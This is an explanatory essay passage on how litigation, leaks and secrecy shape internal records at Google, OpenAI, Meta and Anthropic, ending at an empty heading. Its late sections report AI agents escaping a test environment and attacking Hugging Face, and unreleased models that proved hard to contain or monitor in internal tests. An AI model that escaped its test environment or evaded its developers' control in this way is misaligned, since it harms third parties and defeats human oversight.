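OpenAI voluntarily published some of the emails in a blog post responding to Musk's first lawsuit (Fortune, 2024). In one from 2018, Musk wrote about OpenAI's chances against Google, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it". The post also included a 2016 email in which Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because sharing the science could help someone unscrupulous, and Musk's reply, "Yup". The exchange weakened Musk's complaint that OpenAI had betrayed a promise of openness, but it showed that the founders had privately agreed on a narrower meaning of "open" than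 their company's name suggested.

Musk's court filings in November 2024 made more emails public. Sutskever and Brockman sent the most revealing one to Musk and Altman in September 2017, while the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. They told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind could use AGI to become a dictator. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and said the four shouldn't create a structure that would let Musk become one. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked why he wanted to be chief executive. Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

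The email candidly discussed a serious safety question before anyone had decided it. Two people who needed Musk's money put their strongest objection to him in writing, and the others could answer it. A lawyer probably would not have approved the email.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman's notes to himself were blunter. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* says nobody knew about the journal until January 2026, when Musk's lawyers revealed they had hundreds of pages of it. In September 2017, Brockman wrote "This is the only chance we have to get ...", and asked himself "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026).

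Musk's lawyers relied most on the notes from 6 November 2017, when the founders were deciding whether to promise Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The alternative was a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI replied with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer extracts beside the passages Musk had quoted.

| What Musk's filing quoted | What the longer notes add | OpenAI's explanation |
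|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic | On that call, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a b-corp or an ordinary company | Musk had accepted a for-profit, provided that the nonprofit survived in some form |
| "we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever said that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world" | This was a preference, and the founders had shared it with Musk and his staff |
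| If a b-corp followed within three months, "it was a lie" | In the next lines, Brockman drafts a more cautious statement about "concerns" and fundraising | The founders refused to make a promise that they might not keep |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman calls this a "realization", and elsewhere records that Sutskever felt they should not kick Musk out | They kept Musk on the board and tried to raise money for the nonprofit |

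OpenAI's complaint that Musk's filing quoted Brockman out of context is strongest for the first passage. The filing presented a few words about philanthropy as resistance to a commercial company, when Brockman had been discussing how to set one up. The third passage also reads differently in full. Brockman thought a certain promise would be a lie and went straight on to a more honest version, as a conscientious person might in a private journal.

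But some of the longer extracts are worse for Brockman than the short ones. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He also expected Musk to say, correctly, that the founders had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit "just without him". OpenAI chose these extracts itself and left a gap in the middle of one, so readers also had to trust its editing.

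The two sides disagreed most about what Musk had been told. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman assured him at the November meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a formal commitment, with two more board seats and a promise that the founders wouldn't quit for a while, and that they never agreed to it. Both accounts could be true, since Brockman and Altman could have reassured Musk without agreeing to his terms. Gonzalez Rogers cited evidence that Altman had said he "remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure" and that Brockman had given similar assurances. She accepted that some readings of the notes were innocent, but another would support a claim of fraud, so a trial would have to decide between them.

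The journal is less about safety than about money and control. In the September call notes, Sutskever proposed defining the company's mission as minimising "ex risk", or existential risk, "by building friendly AGI". He thought a new company bound to that mission would be better than an ordinary one beside the nonprofit. OpenAI also says that Musk, when asked about succession, talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI made that claim in commentary written during the lawsuit, and the extracts it published do not include the remark.

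### The trial

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman on 4 May 2026 about the billion-dollar entry. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The question was rhetorically effective, but it didn't establish what Brockman had told Musk in 2017, although wanting a billion dollars gave him a motive to mislead a donor who stood in his way.

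OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, on condition that he control it. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls the November journal entry the most damaging evidence against the company. But on 18 May a jury of nine took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim against Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI, also failed.

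The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They did not decide whether Brockman and Altman had deceived Musk. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

The jury found that Musk had missed the time limit for suing, which protected Brockman from liability. By then, millions of people could read what Brockman had written in his diary about Musk and about money more than eight years earlier.

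### Studies of lawsuits and disclosure

Accounting researchers have measured how lawsuits change what companies tell investors, which is much easier to study than what executives tell each other. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) compared companies' disclosures before and after shareholders sued over them, using 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After the lawsuits, the companies told investors no more than before, and if anything less.

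A company that has just been sued may disclose less for other reasons, such as poor results. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) avoided much of this problem by using state laws that made one kind of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare companies the laws covered with companies they did not yet cover. Once the risk of a lawsuit fell, companies issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results.

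Lawsuits can also push companies to disclose bad news early. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) studied 93 NASDAQ companies. Managers warned investors early about roughly a quarter of large negative earnings surprises, but gave early notice of fewer than a tenth of other results. Skinner's explanation was that shareholders are more likely to sue over bad news if managers have withheld it.

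Investors can sue over a warning they never received, so managers have a legal reason to give one. An engineer who keeps quiet about a colleague's mistake usually faces no comparable risk. This suggests that lawsuits discourage internal warnings more than public ones, though that is an inference from studies of public statements. Google's exhibits are more direct evidence, because they show a company telling employees to change how they write and citing lawsuits as the reason. They don't show how much less people wrote, since the best evidence of that would have been the chats Google deleted.

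### Keeping notes or deleting them

A lawyer advising an AI lab could conclude that deleting chats, as Google did, is less risky than keeping candid records. Google lost all three cases, but the deletions themselves led only to some legal fees and one unfavorable jury instruction, and nobody will ever read the missing chats. Brockman broke no rule by keeping a journal, but Musk's lawyers read it back to him in front of reporters.

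Deletion also destroys evidence that could help a company. OpenAI could answer the excerpts Musk quoted from Brockman's diary because Brockman had kept the surrounding lines, including those where he talked himself out of making a false promise. Google could not show that its missing chats were harmless, so jurors were free to assume that the chats would have hurt its case. A company that teaches its staff to leave no record invites this suspicion even if it has nothing to hide.

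Drake's 2008 complaint is also more serious for a lab than for a search company. He wanted to look up links and old decisions, but a safety researcher may need to know why a colleague decided six months ago that a strange test result was harmless. The researcher can't look that up in a chat that was deleted after a day.

Managers can reduce the legal danger of a written warning by acting on it. If a lab delays a release because of an engineer's memo, the memo helps show a court that the company was careful, but if the lab ignores it and someone gets hurt, the memo proves that the company knew. Lawyers who discourage such memos, as Meta's lawyers later did with some research on harm to users, reduce the risk of creating damaging evidence but also lose evidence that could help the company's defense.

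The leading labs may no longer be free to delete much of this material. Since August 2025, OpenAI has faced lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for users' suicides, and plaintiffs in such cases will request internal arguments about the product's safeguards. OpenAI has to keep relevant messages, including any that its staff write while the cases continue. It has no duty to write down spoken conversations, so employees who want to avoid leaving evidence can still lawfully talk instead.

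## Meta's research on user harm after the 2021 leak

Google's and OpenAI's internal writing became public mainly through lawsuits, but Meta's research on its users first came out through a leak in 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. Lawsuits later revealed much more. The work resembled safety research at an AI lab in that employees studied whether a product was hurting people and reported the results to managers who could change the product.

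### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Journal began its series "The Facebook Files" that September. The studies of teenagers on Instagram caused the most anger. Researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

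Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Teenagers' opinions about what an app does to them are also weak evidence of what it causes. Colleagues who knew how the survey worked could take these limits into account, but most outsiders saw only the headline on the slide.

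In May 2021, a coalition of 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook to drop its plans for a children's version of Instagram (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Facebook paused those plans within two weeks of the Journal's article on teenagers, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October. State attorneys general also opened an investigation. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' 2023 lawsuit to that investigation. Discovery then gave the states far more material than Haugen had taken, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says their claims relied heavily on what discovery produced.

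### How the research changed

In October 2021 Facebook made some internal discussion groups about platform safety and elections private, according to an announcement obtained by The New York Times. About six weeks after Haugen's disclosures, it also changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment, The Washington Post reported in 2025, based on whistleblowers' documents. According to the Post, the company suggested that researchers could reduce the risk of such research by involving lawyers, so that privilege might cover their messages, or by writing more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

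The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) describes four documents containing messages that Meta researchers wrote between November 2022 and July 2023 about lawyers' advice on particular studies. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove findings that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. In the fourth, researchers discussed legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content that they had planned to give to Meta's executives. The advice could therefore have affected what the executives learned.

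Evidence about the overall amount of research is much weaker. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* (2026) says Meta "dramatically curtailed" internal research and data sharing after the leak, but gives no figures. It also quotes the states' complaint, which refers to discussions among Meta's researchers about how to avoid uncovering Instagram users under 13. The leak may have had little to do with those discussions, because the main US law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service when it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. This gives a company a legal reason not to find out, even without leaks.

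### The crime-fraud ruling

Meta gave the four documents to the District of Columbia during discovery in the District's own lawsuit, then demanded them back in 2025, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and ruled on 23 October 2025 that Meta could not have them back.

Williams relied on the *crime-fraud exception*, under which a client loses privilege if it consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. Courts in the District also apply the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work when Meta already faced related lawsuits. She thought this could amount to obscuring the company's liability.

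The District had to show only probable cause, which is far less than proof. Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and found that the exception did not apply. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, sets out the courts' reasoning. The federal court accepted sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that versions from before and after the advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may confidentially advise a company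 on what to study, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

The business groups argued that Williams's approach would discourage companies from talking frankly to their lawyers. They pointed out that lawyers routinely correct drafts in which one employee's speculation reads like the company's conclusion. Some of that editing makes documents more accurate. For example, adding "among girls who already felt bad about their bodies" at a lawyer's request would have made the 2019 slide more accurate. Removing a finding because an investigator might use it is different, since the finding could be accurate.

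In May 2026 the federal magistrate judge, Peter Kang, reached a sensible compromise in a dispute over another edited slide deck. He kept the lawyers' messages privileged but ordered Meta to hand over the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The states could then see what had changed without reading the legal advice. This approach doesn't help if a lawyer persuades a team to drop a study before it starts, because there is no original document to hand over.

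The District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's orders in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it said it would step in at that stage only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. The refusal therefore does not mean the court agreed with her reasoning. The District settled its lawsuit in August, so an ordinary appeal is unlikely to resolve the disagreement with California.

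### The virtual reality studies

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research since Congress scrutinized the company in 2021. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about how virtual reality products affected young users.

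Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Savage had led research on youth safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger relative through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn says his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the boy's specific allegations, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025).

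A letter from Senator Blackburn's office, citing exhibits from the whistleblowers, says researchers received explicit guidance not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. The slide that embarrassed the company in 2021 was about these subjects. One whistleblower also said that bullying and grooming in virtual reality had not been studied.

Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that privacy rules require it to delete data from such children if it lacks a parent's consent. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) told senators that Meta's response was untruthful. Privacy law could explain why someone deleted a recording, but a report can usually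 describe an allegation without identifying the child.

Lever also said Meta had approved "nearly 180" studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. The figure appears in techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*, a copy of a news report. That is about four studies a month, so the research did not stop. But "social issues" is a broad category, and Meta did not say how many proposals it had turned down or how many of the approved studies covered grooming. A company could approve that many studies and still forbid the few questions that most worried its researchers. Savage left in 2023, so she has no direct knowledge of studies approved after that.

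### The 2026 trials

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026, first in New Mexico and then in Los Angeles, where YouTube was also a defendant. The Los Angeles plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her side used Meta documents acknowledging that beauty filters can worsen body dissatisfaction. At a pretrial hearing, a lawyer on her side said the companies' records described "the exact type of harm" K.G.M. claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

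The judge let the $6 million Los Angeles verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. EPIC puts the whole judgment at nearly $1 billion. Internal research was prominent in these disputes, but we can't tell from a verdict how much the jurors relied on it.

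The states' federal lawsuit went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. The states accused Meta of hiding its research and cited a document that described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned on an optional reminder to take a break. He said his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to "protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits".

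This account relies on Volichenko's memory of a conversation. If it is accurate, the threat of lawsuits helped fund a safety team but gave its managers little reason to care whether the team's work succeeded.

Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories for up to $17.1 billion. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal that day but raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. On 30 October, Meta settled with another young plaintiff during jury selection in Los Angeles, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

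### Does exposure punish research?

Meta paid people to look for harm, and prosecutors and plaintiffs then used the results to argue that it had known and done nothing. If Meta had never surveyed teenage girls, Haugen would have had no slide to copy, and executives could have truthfully told Congress that they knew of no such problem. A manager at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to do this kind of research.

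Not knowing about a harm gives a company only limited protection, though. A court can hold it responsible for dangers it should have discovered, and doctors, parents and outside academics can study harm without its help. TikTok's and Snap's internal documents also came up in the Los Angeles litigation, so Meta was not the only company whose own staff had supplied evidence against it.

Those who favour exposure can point to how Meta handled some findings while they were private. In January 2020 it ran an experiment, Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on posts. Earlier research had suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. According to Platformer, the attorneys general presented evidence that Meta expected hiding like counts to cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and that it then declined to hide them by default.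 Meta has long said the results were inconclusive. Under the 2026 settlement, it must hide like counts from teenagers by default.

Although the researchers had apparently been candid, their findings did not lead to that change for more than six years. Even when confidentiality protects honest research inside a company, managers may not act on the results.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern research from different periods. The public benefited from studies by researchers who didn't expect outsiders to read them. The leak harmed later studies because researchers now expect outside readers. A second leaker might find much less to copy than Haugen did, even if the product were just as harmful.

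One way around this is to have outsiders do more of the research. Under the settlement, Meta will share data with an independent research foundation, but only from users who consent, and they may differ from those who refuse. Bansal and Hendrix report that an independent auditor with access to internal documents and communications will also check whether Meta complies. They quote Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

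### Telling fear from a budget cut

Meta had other reasons to do less research after 2021. It announced 11,000 layoffs on 9 November 2022, three days before the earliest of the four documents in the District's case. It had also started to become less open before the leak. In April 2021 it broke up the team behind CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track which posts were popular.

Meta probably did not restrict its virtual reality research for lack of money, since it kept spending on the division as the annual operating loss grew from about $10 billion in 2021 to about $16 billion in 2023. Fear of lawsuits is a more likely reason, but the lawsuits might have come even without Haugen's leak, because attorneys general were already pressing the company about children.

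Good evidence would come from comparing Meta's research on harm with its other research. Suppose studies of harm fell from 100 a year to 50, while studies of product design fell from 400 to 320. If the 20% fall in design studies reflects general cuts, the same 20% cut would have left 80 studies of harm. The further drop from 80 to 50 could be due to fear of exposure or a change in the company's priorities.

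| Evidence to collect | If staff feared exposure | If the budget shrank | If priorities changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that disappeared | Mostly those on harm | A similar share of every kind | Mostly those on products that Meta cared less about |
| Who stopped them | Lawyers or communications staff | Managers with spending targets | Product leaders |
| Timing | Soon after leaks, lawsuits or official demands | Soon after layoffs | Soon after a new plan |
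| Wording of the remaining studies | Vaguer after legal review | Little change | Little change |

The four documents from 2022 and 2023 fit the first explanation on three of these points, because lawyers gave the advice, the subject was harm and Meta was already facing lawsuits. But four documents are too few to show how common such advice was at a company with tens of thousands of employees. Meta could settle much of the question without revealing any findings if it published how many studies its researchers proposed on each subject each year, and how many its lawyers approved, altered or refused.

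## Secrecy agreements, dismissals and whistleblowing at AI labs

While Meta's lawyers tried to control what its researchers wrote, OpenAI tried to control what employees said after they left. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company "for the rest of their lives". Admitting that the agreement existed would also have broken it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. That equity could be worth millions of dollars, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

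Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, the papers gave that company sweeping power over what employees had earned, and Altman had signed them. He therefore had the opportunity to read the clause, though his signature doesn't prove that he did.

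OpenAI dropped the terms that month, but only after someone leaked the documents. It told former employees it would not enforce them. Altman's defence did not resolve the problem, because the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never acted on it. People who signed kept quiet, and since they could not mention the agreement, outsiders had no way to count them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a secrecy agreement, even though he expected that refusing would cost his family most of its wealth. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He partly blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff.

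### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on keeping advanced AI safe and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Its reporters could not say what the two were accused of leaking.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies, and that the few colleagues and leaders who read it mostly called it helpful. Some weeks later, he said, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes him as saying that leaders were "very unhappy", apparently because the directors had then pressed them about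 security. The human resources department gave him an official warning and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive.

The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about future safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive details and that colleagues often shared work this way. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being fired and not just warned.

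An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had told its board about the security incident before he joined. That does not fit his timeline, so he and OpenAI may have meant different incidents.

Aschenbrenner accepts that he sent a document outside the company and that OpenAI gave this as a reason for dismissing him. He and OpenAI disagree about whether he would have kept his job if he had not written to the board. Only he has publicly described the meeting at which he was dismissed, but OpenAI's denial covered only his departure, not the earlier warning. If OpenAI disciplined him for telling directors about a security weakness, it punished the kind of report that board oversight depends on, whatever it later decided about the other document.

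### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have earned.
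2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that people protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff decide when to disclose secrets, and that some disclosures could be dangerous. For example, an account of how a safeguard fails may help someone get past it. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to attack the launch in public. The researchers would then know less about the dangers they were supposed to catch.

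The signatories had partly anticipated this. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. In practice, the letter leaves employees to decide whether a process is adequate, which gives a company a strong reason to build a channel they trust. But a sincere employee can still be wrong about the danger, and confidential information can't be made secret again after it is published.

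### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It protects *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

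Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. Each month they must update the person who made a report, and at least once a quarter they must brief officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

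In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which still appears to be pending as of December 2026.

| | "Right to warn" letter | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Current and former employees | Employees responsible for safety risks | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | Any concern about risk | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security weaknesses |
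| To whom | The board, regulators, an independent body and, in some cases, the public | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

The bill covers security weaknesses, so it would fit a memo like Aschenbrenner's. Under SB 53, he would first have had to show that his job made him a covered employee. He might also have had to argue that directors have authority over him, because SB 53 does not name them as recipients of reports. Neither the bill nor SB 53 protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

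Company policies can fill some of these gaps. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven AI companies, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy at least lets employees check the rules without first telling a manager that they are thinking of using them. In 2024 Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly, after admitting that some of its severance agreements had contained such terms.

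### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says the attack contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, said the leading labs were "gaming with our lives". *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called OpenAI's culture "broken".

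Employees who stayed also spoke openly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni of OpenAI, who posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Such criticism had some effect. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that researchers had criticised. But top researchers are hard to replace, so they can take risks that most employees can't.

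On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang each described a different reason for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, according to Forlini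 (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

In a joint letter on 8 October, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers said their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They also denied telling The Information about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

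OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator, implying that this work was part of it. A research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

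Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang's explanation covers why she had access to the mailbox, but not whether she used it after she stopped needing it. A company must be able to dismiss someone who reads an executive's email without permission, even if that person also worries about safety. Korbak's case is more troubling if his account is accurate. He had been told to share information with METR, so whether he was doing his job or breaking the rules depended on details that he says OpenAI would not give him. His colleagues had no better way to learn those details. If they know only that he somehow said too much, they may avoid talking to outside evaluators at all, rather than just avoiding whatever disclosure was forbidden.

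OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep quiet in public, including the three employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but neither would have prevented it from giving each employee a written explanation.

SB 53 might offer only limited help. The act does not list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures, so it would not by itself protect what Korbak told METR. It would help him more if he could show that OpenAI had punished him for warning his managers.

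### The November 2026 Axios reports

Axios published two reports on consecutive days about private views at the labs. In the first, on 24 November, Mills described employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

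Neither company denied in its reply that staff were having this debate. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a tiny fraction of the staff, and the report does not give the number who worked at each company.

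Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. The executives may not have received warnings, or they may have heard them and disagreed. The difference matters to a board because better reporting channels would solve only the first problem.

The second report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), was more disputed. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also mentioned an old product slide, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

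Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought letting AI govern would be "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

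Both sides could be right, because they were defending different claims. Mills attributed the view to some employees, and her sources spoke of handing over some decisions to AI. The phrase about forfeiting free will came from critics, who thought this would be the eventual result. Amodei rejected that phrase for himself but did not show that his employees held no such view. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had told The New York Times that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", which the headline did not mention.

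The employees' views lost even more context because Axios summarized them instead of publishing the discussions. WIRED's quotations from Amodei's 2025 message about Gulf money let readers see his reasoning and his doubts. An anonymous summary doesn't show whether someone was stating a firm belief, testing an argument or describing a fear. The slide has the same problem, since "god in a box" could be a serious goal or a joke.

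If the people building superintelligent AI expect it to take over important decisions, everyone else has a stake in that discussion and still has a good reason to want to know about it. Anthropic could give a fuller account by publishing the arguments its staff make on each side, without naming who made them.

### What leak hunts cost

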